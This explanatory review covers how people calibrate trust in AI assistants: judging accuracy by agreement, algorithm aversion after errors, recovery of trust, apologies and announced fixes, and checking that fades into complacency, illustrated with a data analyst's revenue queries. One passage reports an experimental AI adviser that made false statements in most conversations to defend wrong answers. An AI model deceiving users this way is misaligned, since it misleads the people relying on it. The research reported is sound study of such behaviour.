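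```
agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)
```

Someone who is right 70% of the time agrees with an 80%-accurate adviser on 62% of questions, and with a 60%-accurate adviser on 54%. Over enough questions, she can tell which adviser is better without seeing a correct answer. Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with 46 people, who judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard advice. More accurate advisers had more influence even on participants who got no feedback on individual answers.

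Judging an adviser by how often it agrees with you fails when you both make the same mistakes. In an experiment with 46 people, researchers created some advisers who tended to agree with participants when the participants were wrong. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy, although accurate advisers still had slightly more influence on participants' answers.

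The formula also helps to explain the results of Jones and colleagues. If *a* is 50%, the agreement rate is 50% however good or bad the adviser is. Each of their students was right about two of the first four questions and wrong about the other two, felt sure of all four answers, and saw the adviser agree with two of them however accurate it was. The students therefore could not use agreement to judge the adviser, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept them from learning. People who knew the subject better might have recognized the unhelpful adviser.

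An analyst who checks only whether a revenue total looks right is also judging the assistant by whether it agrees with her expectations. She accepts the incorrect week-six total because it looks plausible, while a correct figure for a terrible week may unfairly lower her trust in the assistant. If she and the assistant both wrongly assume that order amounts exclude refunds, she will accept an incorrect total every Monday.

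Writing her own query is a much better test, because two separately written queries will rarely produce the same wrong total to the dollar unless they share a mistake, whereas two people who are both wrong on a question with two options always agree.

### How far this carries over to analysts

The adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues was trying to win an argument, and it made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer. A data-analysis assistant that double-counts orders isn't trying to persuade anybody, and it may well find the mistake itself if the analyst questions the total. The very high rates of reliance in Experiment 2 are therefore weak evidence about analysts. The one-line hints are closer to a report that just states a figure, and far fewer students followed them. But without feedback, the adviser's record also made no difference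 to whether students followed the hints, and this result is the most likely to apply to analysts.

The students also had less reason to be careful than an analyst who has to answer for a board report. They earned nothing for correct answers, spent little more than a minute on a typical conversation, and dealt with the adviser five times in one session, whereas the analyst has months to notice a pattern. Expertise might help her too, although students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts. On the other hand, the students had an easier contrast to detect. They failed to tell an adviser that was always right from one that was always wrong, while an analyst may need to tell an assistant that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 98% of the time.

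Unlike the students, whom the researchers had told not to look anything up, analysts can also test an answer by reading the query, inspecting the rows or running it again. Running the week-six query again, though, would return the same $1,120,000. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), a study of researchers who work with images of tissue, likewise finds that running an analysis can establish that the code executes, but judging whether it suits the scientific question may require going back to the images and knowing the specimen. For the revenue report, the analyst would need to go back to the finance ledger. Many of the questions people ask an assistant have no such record to check against. For example, if she asks how many customers who first bought in a sale came back within a year, probably nobody has worked it out before.

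Most analysts get some feedback, but it is delayed or incomplete. Finance may correct a total when it closes its books weeks later, without saying what was wrong. Complaints are selective, since a regional manager is more likely to write in when sales look too low than when they look 12% too high. Jones and colleagues tested only authoritative feedback or none, and they leave indirect and less trustworthy feedback to future work.

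Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that feedback can be useful even if it doesn't arrive with each answer. People in that experiment changed how much they relied on the AI after seeing its overall accuracy. An analyst could get a similar figure by comparing the last 20 revenue reports with the ledger once a quarter. She would also find errors that she had missed in her own checks and could not have found by rereading the reports.

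## Overcorrection: avoiding the assistant after seeing it err

Suppose finance does catch the double count and tells the analyst. She stops using the assistant and goes back to writing the revenue query herself. This might be algorithm aversion, which means avoiding an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even though it does better than the alternative. It might also be sensible, depending on how her own queries compare with the assistant's, but she may never have counted her own mistakes.

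Algorithm aversion is easy to confuse with a justified loss of trust or an existing dislike of algorithms. When the analyst lowers her estimate from 0.90 to 0.82, she trusts the assistant less because she has learned something about it, and she may keep using it. Someone who never wanted a machine writing her reports would have avoided it in week one too, even if she now gives the week-six error as her reason. To separate that dislike from a reaction to the error, a researcher needs a comparison group that has not seen the algorithm fail.

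Researchers define "algorithm aversion" differently. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, quotes one definition that covers anybody who discounts a computer's advice more heavily than identical advice from a person. That definition doesn't require the person to have seen the computer err or to have chosen a worse alternative, which is one reason studies of algorithm aversion can seem to contradict each other.

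### The forecasting experiments

The best-known evidence comes from five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In three of them, participants played a business school admissions officer. They saw a real former student's application data, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast that student's success as a percentile of the class. In the other two, participants forecast each US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

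In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group made practice forecasts and learned the true results, one saw the model's forecasts and the true results, one did both, and one skipped the practice. People then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, except in Study 4, where they chose between the model's forecasts and an earlier participant's. In Study 2, the researchers put everyone in the group that did both, to test whether how they paid people made a difference.

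People had to choose one of the two sources for all their paid forecasts. In Studies 1 and 4, they made ten paid forecasts and earned $1 for each one that came within five percentiles of the truth. In Studies 3a and 3b, they made only one, which earned $1 if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank it was off.

| Study | People | Forecast | Model's average error | Human's average error | Fall in share choosing the model |
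|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Student percentile | 22.1 | 26.6 | about 40 points |
| 2 | 206 | Student percentile | 22.6 | 28.6 | no comparison group |
| 3a | 410 | State rank | 4.5 | 8.9 | about 13 points |
| 3b | 1,036 | State rank | 4.3 | 8.3 | about 15 points |
| 4 | 354 | Student percentile | 22.0 | 26.6 | about 24 points |

The last column compares people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who never saw the model's. Its figures are approximate because they are calculated from the significance tests that Dietvorst and colleagues report. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) note that most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose the model. This is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms as the main explanation.

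Some of the people who abandoned the model had a decent reason. In Study 1, 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts had beaten the model over the 15 practice rounds. Excluding them reduces the fall in the share of people betting on the model to roughly 33 percentage points. In Study 3a, excluding people who beat the model reduces the fall to about 10 points, which could be chance. But in the other three comparisons, people who had seen the model win were still clearly less likely to bet on it.

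The experiments support a short argument:

1. People lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after the same mistake.
2. The algorithm is still better than the human.
3. So people who have seen both make mistakes tend to choose the worse one.

The argument also depends on people acting on their confidence. They mostly did, but when they were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model make forecasts. Differences in confidence therefore don't explain the whole effect.

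### Whether people lose confidence faster in an algorithm

In Study 1, people who had not seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, while people who had seen them rated it at 2.5 or 2.6. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was between 2.5 and 2.7 in every group, whether or not they had just seen 15 of their own forecasts turn out wrong. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that allow the comparison, but only in Study 4 did seeing the human perform reliably lower confidence in the human.

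People also started out expecting far more of the model than of themselves, which complicates the apparent double standard. In Study 3b, people without any practice expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. Those who had seen its forecasts expected 15, so their trust was more accurate but still much too high. People without practice expected to get 17 states right themselves, while those who had practised expected 8 (the true figure was about two). Experience cut both expectations by about half, so on this measure people were no harsher on the model than on themselves.

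In the same study, people who had seen both the model's results and their own estimated the model's average error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3. They correctly believed that the model was better, but many still made the bad decision to bet on themselves.

A further objection is that an algorithm's mistake may be more informative than a person's, because the algorithm is more likely to repeat it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If humans did improve more, it would be reasonable to lose more confidence in the model after an error, for the same reason that a misread column justifies a larger drop in trust than a careless join. But people's forecasts hardly improved in these experiments. The average human error in Study 1 was 26.7 percentiles during practice, among those who saw both sets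 of forecasts, and 26.6 afterwards across all participants. In Study 3b it was 8.3 ranks both times.

The belief still seems to matter, and it can be changed. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five experiments with 1,167 people, in which participants used algorithms more when they were labelled as "learning". A data-analysis assistant falls between an algorithm that learns and one that doesn't, since it won't necessarily repeat the faulty join but may not learn from a correction either.

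### Insulin doses and repeated choices

The most direct challenge comes from Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, which examined 221,000 real decisions about insulin doses, in which patients could follow an algorithm or their own judgment. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but they increased their use of it by a larger amount after making a mistake themselves.

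Suppose, using invented percentages, that a patient follows the algorithm 60% of the time. If a bad dose from the algorithm lowers that to 58%, and a bad dose she chose herself then raises it to 63%, she relies on the algorithm more than before, although she has seen it fail. Feedback could therefore increase the use of an algorithm even while each of its errors reduces trust in it somewhat.

Field data can't fully explain such a pattern, because the mistakes weren't randomly assigned and the patients who kept using the algorithm may have been the ones who liked it. Lin also ran a controlled laboratory experiment, in which the asymmetry favoured humans when people made a single choice, as in the forecasting studies, but favoured the algorithm when they chose repeatedly.

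The analyst's position is closer to the patient's. She decides every Monday whether to use the assistant, can go back to it after a week without it, and doesn't have to commit to ten reports at once. So the size of the effect in the forecasting experiments probably doesn't predict her behavior well. One important difference from the patient is that she may hear about the assistant's errors without ever learning of her own. If finance checks only the AI-written reports, a mistake in a query she wrote herself will never push her back towards the assistant.

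### Bad advice, replacement and convention

Other experiments find a harsher reaction to algorithms under some conditions. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) compared forecasting advice from a human and from an automated adviser. People did not use the human's advice more overall, but after receiving bad advice, they reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one. This is good evidence that errors matter more when a machine makes them, and it shows that this reaction can occur in people with no general preference for human advice.

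Relying less on the assistant is a milder reaction than abandoning it. For example, an analyst might average the assistant's revenue estimate with her own instead of accepting it outright.

In later experiments, reported in *Mortal Versus Machine*, Prahl (2018) also replaced a human adviser with an automated one, and found that this increased people's tendency to judge automation more harshly than humans. An analyst may therefore be less forgiving of the double count if the assistant took over the Monday report from a well-liked colleague than if the analyst had used the assistant from the start.

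People's sense of what is normal also affects how they judge an error. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) ran two studies with 1,199 people in total, reported in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. In one, participants read about a college that tested its admissions process by slipping the applications of 30 students who had failed to graduate into a pile of 100 old applications. The reviewer, either a human officer or an algorithm, missed 16 of the 30. Half the participants read that humans had done this job for the past ten years and still did it at most colleges, and the other half read the same about algorithms. Participants then rated how serious the mistake was and how much it concerned them, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 6.

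| Who normally does the job | Score when the algorithm erred | Score when the human erred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

The gap between how severely people judged the algorithm and the human shrank by more than half, mostly because they judged the human more severely. They were barely more forgiving of the algorithm. If algorithms were the convention, participants could even show a bias against the human who had erred when they recommended who should do the job in future.

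These participants judged a story and did not have to rely on the reviewer. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's stated preference for one kind of adviser does not predict whether or how they use its advice. So the framing study is better evidence about how a manager might react to a report of the week-six error than about what the analyst would do with the next query.

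### Belief or distaste

Antoniou separates two possible sources of aversion. One is the belief that algorithms are less able, and the other is a distaste for choosing them even when they are just as good. In her mathematical model, a person approves an answer when

```
expected quality given the answer and its source ≥ distaste for that source
```

The quality a person expects from an answer depends on what she already believes about its source and what she can tell from the answer itself. The easier the answer is to judge, the less her earlier belief matters. Aversion based on belief should therefore fade as evidence about quality improves, but aversion based on distaste should not. If an analyst has stopped using the assistant because she thinks it gets three reports in ten wrong, twenty reports that match the ledger ought to persuade her to use it again, but they won't if she simply dislikes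 it.

Antoniou tested the model in a preregistered experiment. Participants were told that five answers to economic questions came from either human economists or AI chatbots, then judged whether the answers were correct. They did not favour the answers attributed to humans. This result weakens the case that people widely dislike AI answers, but Antoniou did not compare people's judgments before and after they learned of an error, so it provides little evidence about how quickly they lose confidence.

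These results make it hard to claim that people generally lose confidence in algorithms faster than in other people. The faster loss appears in single choices and after bad advice, and it is stronger where a human is the normal choice. In the evidence on repeated use, which is closest to an analyst's routine, the algorithm's errors drive users away less than users' own errors bring them back.

### Whether the assistant is still the better option

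In the forecasting studies, the researchers knew that the model was better. The human forecasters made 15–29% more error with the students and 90–97% more with the airline passengers. An analyst rarely has such a figure for her own queries, and leaving an assistant that does worse than handwritten SQL is no mistake, however angry she is when she does it. (Experiments with SQL users give some idea of both error rates, but the answer will vary with the person and the database.)

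She should also compare how often each method leaves a wrong total after checking. Suppose 5% of her handwritten queries are wrong, and she expects the assistant to be wrong 18% of the time after week six. If she compares every total with the finance ledger, and this catches nine errors in ten, the chance of sending out a wrong total falls to 0.5% by hand and 1.8% with the assistant. At ten hours per missed error, as in Lijo's example, that 1.3-point difference amounts to about eight minutes per report. If writing the query takes her an hour longer than asking for it, she should keep the assistant.

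The answer changes if she can't check the total or hasn't fixed the cause of the error:

| Situation | Wrong totals sent with the assistant | Wrong totals sent by hand | Extra time by hand that is worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty join, ledger available | 1.8% | 0.5% | 8 minutes |
| Misread column not yet fixed, ledger available | 6.4% | 0.5% | 35 minutes |
| Faulty join, nothing to check against | 18% | 5% | 78 minutes |

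The second row uses the earlier estimate of 0.36 for the misread column. All three rows leave out the time for checking and repairs, and assume that 95% of her own queries are right. If only 80% are right, she does worse by hand than with the assistant, even with nothing to check against, and takes longer. That would be the situation Dietvorst and colleagues had in mind.

"Better" can also mean being right more often or losing less on average, and these don't always go together. Suppose an assistant is wrong in one report out of ten, by $120,000, and an analyst is wrong in two out of ten, by $10,000 each time. The assistant is right more often, but its average error is $12,000 per report, against her $2,000. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, a set of five preregistered studies with 1,351 people, found that experienced participants tended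 to choose the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. An analyst who did the same would keep using the assistant when she should rely on her own work. So an analyst who stops using a usually accurate assistant because its rare errors are enormous isn't necessarily averse to algorithms.

### When people can change the output

In the forecasting experiments, people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. Dietvorst and colleagues relaxed this rule in a follow-up. They asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts. People who could change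 the forecasts also forecast more accurately and earned more as a result.

A second study, with 816 people, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to ten, five or two percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. On average, those allowed ten percentiles moved a forecast by only five, and those allowed two moved it by 1.3.

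People in these two studies chose before they had used the model, knowing only its average error. The third study, with 818 people, comes closer to the analyst's situation after week six. Participants made ten forecasts, either using the model's figures unchanged or adjusting them, and then learned how well they had done. Those who could adjust the figures were more likely to think the model better than themselves and to choose an algorithm for the next ten forecasts. Adjustments limited to ten percentiles led to better forecasts after feedback than unlimited ones.

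In an earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues also stated that letting people adjust an algorithm's output keeps them from losing confidence in it after it errs. In the summary of the published version, they claim only that people who can make adjustments are more satisfied, think more highly of the algorithm and are more willing to use it again, so those findings are safer to rely on.

An analyst who can read SQL has far more control than these participants. She doesn't have to choose between a 12% overstatement and an hour of writing, because she can correct the query:

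```
SELECT o.region, SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o
WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM shipments s
  WHERE s.order_id = o.order_id
)
GROUP BY o.region
```

This version checks whether an order has shipped without creating a second row for a second parcel, so each order counts once. If the follow-up results apply here, analysts who can make such repairs should be less likely to abandon the assistant than colleagues who see only the final figure. However, participants in these experiments edited forecasts, not queries. Their changes usually replaced part of a better estimate with a worse one, whereas an analyst who fixes the query removes a definite mistake.

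People were almost as willing to use the model when they could adjust its output by two percentiles as when they could adjust it by ten, which suggests that they wanted some control but didn't much mind how little. Letting an analyst rename columns or change the date format might similarly keep her using an assistant without making any total more accurate. An analyst who can't read the query could return to the assistant because she can edit it, even though she needs to check its results against the ledger.

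### Which reactions to the week-six error are too strong

Overcorrection is a loss of trust or use greater than the error justifies. It is broader than algorithm aversion, in which an analyst gives up the assistant for something worse. An analyst whose trust rating falls from 9 out of 10 to 3 because of one faulty join has overcorrected, even if she still uses the assistant for every report.

She isn't overcorrecting if she goes back to handwritten queries for a day or two while she looks into the cause, or if she compares each new total with the ledger. She might reasonably go further for a board report, where a wrong figure could waste a hundred hours instead of ten. With the ledger check in place, writing the report's query by hand would be worth up to 78 extra minutes.

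Permanently writing every revenue query by hand is harder to defend. If this takes the analyst an extra hour each week, and she has already fixed the join and can check results against the ledger, she is using 60 minutes to avoid an expected loss of about eight. If her own queries are also wrong more often than the assistant's, her choice is clearly algorithm aversion. Giving up the assistant's charts as well because of a bad join would be a further mistake.

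A manager's ban on the assistant across a whole department is harder to judge. Some analysts may write better SQL than the assistant and lose only time, while others may write worse SQL and send out more wrong totals than before. The ban would be an overcorrection for the second group even if it were reasonable for the first, and the manager might not find out, because nobody had been comparing reports made without the assistant with the ledger.

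## Recovery: when returning trust is justified and when it becomes overtrust

An analyst who keeps using the assistant after the week-six error will probably come to trust it again. Suppose her trust rating drops from 9 out of 10 to 6 when finance reports the double count, then returns to 9 by week sixteen. She may have seen enough correct reports to justify a 9, but she may also have stopped thinking about the error or believed a message from the supplier that it had fixed the problem. Her ratings could be the same in each case.

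### Learning, forgetting and reassurance

If the analyst is learning from correct reports, her trust should rise when someone confirms a figure and otherwise stay the same, even after a month without using the assistant. If she is forgetting the error, the month off should raise her trust by itself, and a reminder of the double count should lower it again. If she is reassured by an apology or explanation, her trust should jump right after she gets it, before the assistant delivers another figure. People who got no such message should not show that jump, even if the reports they get later are just as good.

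To tell these three influences apart, a researcher would have to ask about trust right after any message and again at the start of each session, before the participant sees a new answer. A rating taken at the end of a session mixes all three.

Forgetting an error is also different from giving all old evidence less weight, as the analyst might after a model update. If she discounts the successes and the error equally, her estimate stays at 0.82. If she drops only the error, it rises to 0.90. A month without new evidence may therefore be a reason to be less sure of her estimate, but not to raise it.

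### How much recovery the evidence supports

Under the updating rule, the analyst needs nine confirmed reports to get back to 0.90. Suppose the assistant delivers nine more reports that all look fine, but she confirms only three of them against the finance ledger. Her estimate should be 12/14, or 0.86. If her trust is back at 0.90, it is slightly higher than her evidence supports.

Whether an analyst's returning trust is overtrust depends on how reliable the assistant is. If it is right 95% of the time, she still trusts it too little. She can't know its reliability, though, so the number of confirmed reports is her best guide.

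Recovery can also be quick and still justified. Once the analyst has corrected the join, she can ask the assistant to redo nine old reports whose totals finance has already confirmed, instead of waiting nine Mondays. If they all match, she can return to 0.90 the same afternoon. The old reports should include weeks when some orders shipped in two parcels, since the faulty join gives the right total in any other week.

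Looking separately at the correct and incorrect answers an analyst accepts helps show whether she has become careless as her trust has returned. If she accepts more correct answers but no more incorrect ones, the recovery has helped her. If she accepts more of both, she may be checking less.

### How quickly trust returned in experiments

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after each of 40 decisions. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and later had to pick out ones they had seen from pairs of similar pictures. For each decision, they made a choice, saw what an automated aid recommended, chose again and learned whether their final choice was right. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

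On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so it took roughly three correct recommendations to make up for one wrong one. The updating rule also gives three for someone who thinks an aid is right 75% of the time, but it gives nine for someone who thinks the aid is right 90% of the time.

Recovery at this speed could lead to overtrust in a very reliable aid, but there was no obvious sign of it after 40 trials. Final ratings averaged 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. (The scale ran from no trust to complete trust, so these ratings aren't estimates of accuracy and only allow a rough comparison.)

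Participants' trust also depended on whether their own final answers were right. When they first picked the right picture and the aid recommended the wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they stuck with the right one, even though the aid had made the same mistake. By analogy, an analyst who catches the double count before sending the report might lose less trust than one who hears about it from finance, and so have less to regain, although both have learned the same thing about the assistant.

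Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, also found a quick recovery. They had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing advice from an algorithm that occasionally made an error. Trust fell after both early and late errors but soon returned. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too.

Some of that rise might have happened without any error. In a similar experiment, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases, and their trust in highly accurate advice increased over the session. To measure recovery properly, a researcher needs a comparison group that never sees the error.

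Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues included such a group in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* and found a much slower recovery. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgment and then learned the truth. In the comparison group, the AI's confidence was a reasonable guide to its accuracy throughout. Another group saw ten questions like that, then five with wrong answers stated with high confidence, and then 45 more like the first ten.

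| | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, up to question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading answers | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| Five misleading answers | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |

By the end, participants who had seen the misleading answers were almost as good as the others at judging when the AI was right, but they still bet less and so earned less. After the misleading answers, their winnings grew by about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.3 cents in the other group. Someone who judges correctly 90% of the time and can win or lose the amount she bets would earn the most, on average, by betting the full ten cents every time.

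The gap between the groups alone isn't evidence of overcorrection. Suppose a person starts at 0.90 with S at 10, and counts each answer as a success if the stated confidence was a fair guide. Five failures take her down to 0.60, and she needs 45 successes to return to 0.90, which is the number of ordinary questions that followed. Somebody who saw no failures would have reached 0.98 by then. But the bets stayed flat, which doesn't fit the rule, because the estimate should have climbed from 0.60 to 0.85 by question 40.

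### Recovery over several days

Each of these experiments took place in a single session, but Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second chance for a first impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions, held two days apart. In each session, participants twice had to find the one house out of twelve that met a list of requirements, such as a maximum rent. They could search by themselves or ask a recommendation system and check its suggestion by opening the house's details. The system was either right both times in a session or wrong both times. There were eight groups of about 25 people, one for each possible sequence of good and bad sessions.

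The analyst's experience is closest to that of the group that had a good session, then a bad one, then another good one. Their trust fell after the bad session, and after the third it was slightly lower than after the first, though that difference could be due to chance. In the third session, they asked for a suggestion less often than the group that had only good sessions (58% of tasks, compared with 71%). But when they did ask, they submitted the suggested house almost as often (82% of the time, compared with 86%). These percentages combine the rates that Tolmeijer and colleagues report for the separate tasks.

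An analyst could show the same pattern by giving the assistant fewer jobs but accepting its answers as readily as before. Her manager might take the lower use as caution, even though she no longer checks the answers.

Another group had one bad session followed by two good ones. Their trust rose after the first good session and again after the second, so it hadn't fully recovered after the first.

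The two-day breaks also allow a crude test of forgetting. Among the 100 people who got bad advice in the first session, 66% asked for help with the first task of that session and 59% with the first task of the second. Among the 101 who got good advice in the first session, the figure went from 71% to 73%. These results show no sign that people forgot the bad advice within two days, although the changes are small enough to be chance. They don't show whether people forget over months, and neither do the trust ratings, because participants gave those only after receiving new advice.

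### Why the experiments disagree

The number of errors probably explains part of the difference in speed. Kahr and colleagues studied occasional errors, while participants in the betting game saw five confident mistakes in a row. The measure may also matter, since people risk money when they raise a bet but not when they move a trust slider back up. The betting game shows that a person's judgment can recover while they are still reluctant to act on it.

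"Complete recovery" can mean a return to a person's own earlier level of trust or to the level of people who saw no error. In the third session, the good-bad-good group accepted suggestions much more often than it had earlier, when its rate was under 50%, but only as often as people who had never had a bad session. Everyone who got good advice became more willing to accept it over time, so comparing the group with its own earlier rate overstates the recovery.

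The studies of occasional errors are the better guide to a case of one faulty join among many correct reports. They suggest that an analyst's trust would recover after a handful of confirmed successes. How long that takes depends on how often somebody confirms a report. The participants who rated the picture aid got feedback within seconds and finished 40 trials in about ten minutes. If finance confirms one total a month, three successes take three months, and the nine that the rule requires take nine.

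### Apologies and announced fixes

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested whether a message alone could restore trust. Its 300 participants judged an AI's identifications of either shapes or animals. Half the items were familiar, so participants could spot the AI's mistakes, and half were obscure or invented. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, it displayed an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, an announcement that its underlying model had been updated, or no message.

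The announced update worked best. People who saw it ended with trust ratings about 0.7 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw no message. Apologies were reliably more effective only when compared with denials.

People who read about the update also ended up trusting the AI more than they had after the first ten items, when it had been just as accurate, so the extra trust came from the announcement rather than better performance. The higher level wasn't necessarily too high, because a seven-point trust scale can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 80%. The message wasn't exactly misleading, since the AI did improve after it, but a supplier can send the same message whether or not its update has fixed anything. An analyst who reads that the assistant now handles joins better should test it on another order with two parcels before she believes it.

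### Whether an explanation improved decisions or only trust

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tested explanations in a setting closer to an analyst's work. In their second experiment, 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds read three rounds of investment advice from either a human expert or an AI. The advice in the first round was good. In the second round, two-thirds of the participants learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Half of that group then read an explanation of the loss that covered factors such as a decline in the biotech sector and the risk of concentrating investments, and offered some guidance for future decisions.

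Trust fell sharply after the bad advice, but had recovered in both groups by the third round. These are the average ratings out of 7, with human and AI advisers combined:

| Group | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Bad advice, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |
| Good advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |

Explanations gave no visible advantage in trust by the end of Han and Ko's study, although Han and Ko conclude that they helped to repair it. They base this conclusion on the two groups that received bad advice, whose ratings followed significantly different paths over the three rounds. The groups had nearly the same ratings in the first and third rounds, so the difference must come mainly from the second. According to the procedure they describe, participants gave their second-round ratings before they read the explanation.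 A steeper recovery among those who read it would then mostly reflect their lower ratings beforehand.

Trust also ended above its starting level in the group that never received bad advice, so a higher final rating doesn't show that an explanation made trust stronger than before. Han and Ko suggest several possible reasons for the increase, including growing familiarity with the advice format.

The experiment can't show whether explanations led to better decisions, because the investments were hypothetical and Han and Ko recorded only trust, satisfaction and whether people intended to keep using the adviser. Someone who trusts an adviser again after reading about the biotech sector may choose better funds next time, or may be more willing to follow a bad recommendation.

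Srinivasan and Thomason did measure decisions, and used explanations to correct trust in both directions. The AI explained why its answer might be right when a participant's trust was low, and why it might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. The study is much better evidence that explanations can be useful, but it supports adjusting them to the person's current trust, which sometimes means lowering that trust.

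An honest explanation of a data error can also lower an analyst's trust, for example by revealing that the assistant has misread a column every week rather than getting a single join wrong. An explanation that raises her trust regardless of what went wrong reassures her without giving her a reason to trust the assistant more.

### How correct answers reduce checking

Trust can also grow too high without any message. Correct answers lead the analyst to check less, so she finds fewer of the errors that remain. She takes this as a sign that the assistant has improved and checks even less. Automation researchers call this loss of vigilance complacency. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tracked people's trust in an automated system through 20 successes and one or two failures. Manzey's team concluded that successes set off a positive feedback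 loop and failures a negative one. If nobody notices the failures, only the positive loop operates.

Lijo's model of checking lets us work out how far this could go. Suppose the costs are the same as in his example, an analyst asks the assistant several questions a day, and 3% of the answers are wrong. After a bad experience, she believes that 10% are wrong and checks accordingly. She counts every error she misses as a correct answer. After a few months, she adopts the error rate she has seen as her new estimate and repeats the process.

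| Error rate she believes | Checking time per answer | Share of errors she catches | Error rate she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 2.7% |
| 2.7% | 5.9 minutes | 69% | 2.1% |
| 2.1% | 4.5 minutes | 59% | 1.8% |
| 1.8% | 3.7 minutes | 52% | 1.6% |
| 1.6% | 3.1 minutes | 46% | 1.4% |
| 1.4% | 2.4 minutes | 38% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 1.5 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| 0.8% | none | none | none |

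The analyst's first reduction in checking is mostly justified, because she had been overestimating the error rate. She then gradually checks less, and stops once her estimate falls below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, although the assistant is as reliable as it was at the start. With a true error rate of 3%, she should have been spending about six minutes checking each answer.

Her checking doesn't always die out. If 10% of the answers are wrong and she starts with the right estimate, she keeps finding enough errors to stay careful, and her estimate settles at about 9%. With these costs, her checking always dies out if the true error rate is below about 3.4%. So a fairly reliable assistant is more likely to make her complacent than a poor one is, even when its errors are common enough to be worth looking for. In the model, nobody else tells her about errors, but in practice one call from finance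 could send her back to the top of the table.

The house-hunting experiment provides some evidence that good results make people less careful. When people asked for a suggestion in the second session and got a wrong one, those who had just had a good session submitted it 36% of the time (27 of 75), compared with 8% (4 of 52) for those who had just had a bad session. The first session was randomly assigned, so the two groups should be fairly comparable, although people chose when to ask for suggestions.

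But this carelessness did not keep growing. People who had two good sessions followed by a bad one accepted only 11% of the wrong suggestions (4 of 37). Participants may simply have become better at the task, since across all groups they found the right house 92% of the time in the third session, up from 66% in the second. They could also check a suggestion by opening one page and comparing it with a short list. A silent error in a query is much harder to see, so practice may do less to help an analyst catch it.

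*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, reports that participants became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, and cautions that this may not always be appropriate. The dissertation combines laboratory experiments, including one with four sessions over two weeks, with interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Greater tolerance can be reasonable, since one error should matter less after a long good record. Tolerance becomes a problem if the record looks good only because people have stopped checking.

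An analyst can break the loop by making some checks regardless of how much she trusts the assistant. For example, she could pick one answer a day at random and spend twelve minutes checking it, even if she feels sure it is right. If 3% of the answers are wrong and she catches 92% of the errors she looks for, she will find about three errors on average in 100 working days. There is still a 6% chance that she finds none, so finding no errors in that time would not be a good reason to stop checking.

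## How the frequency and order of errors matter

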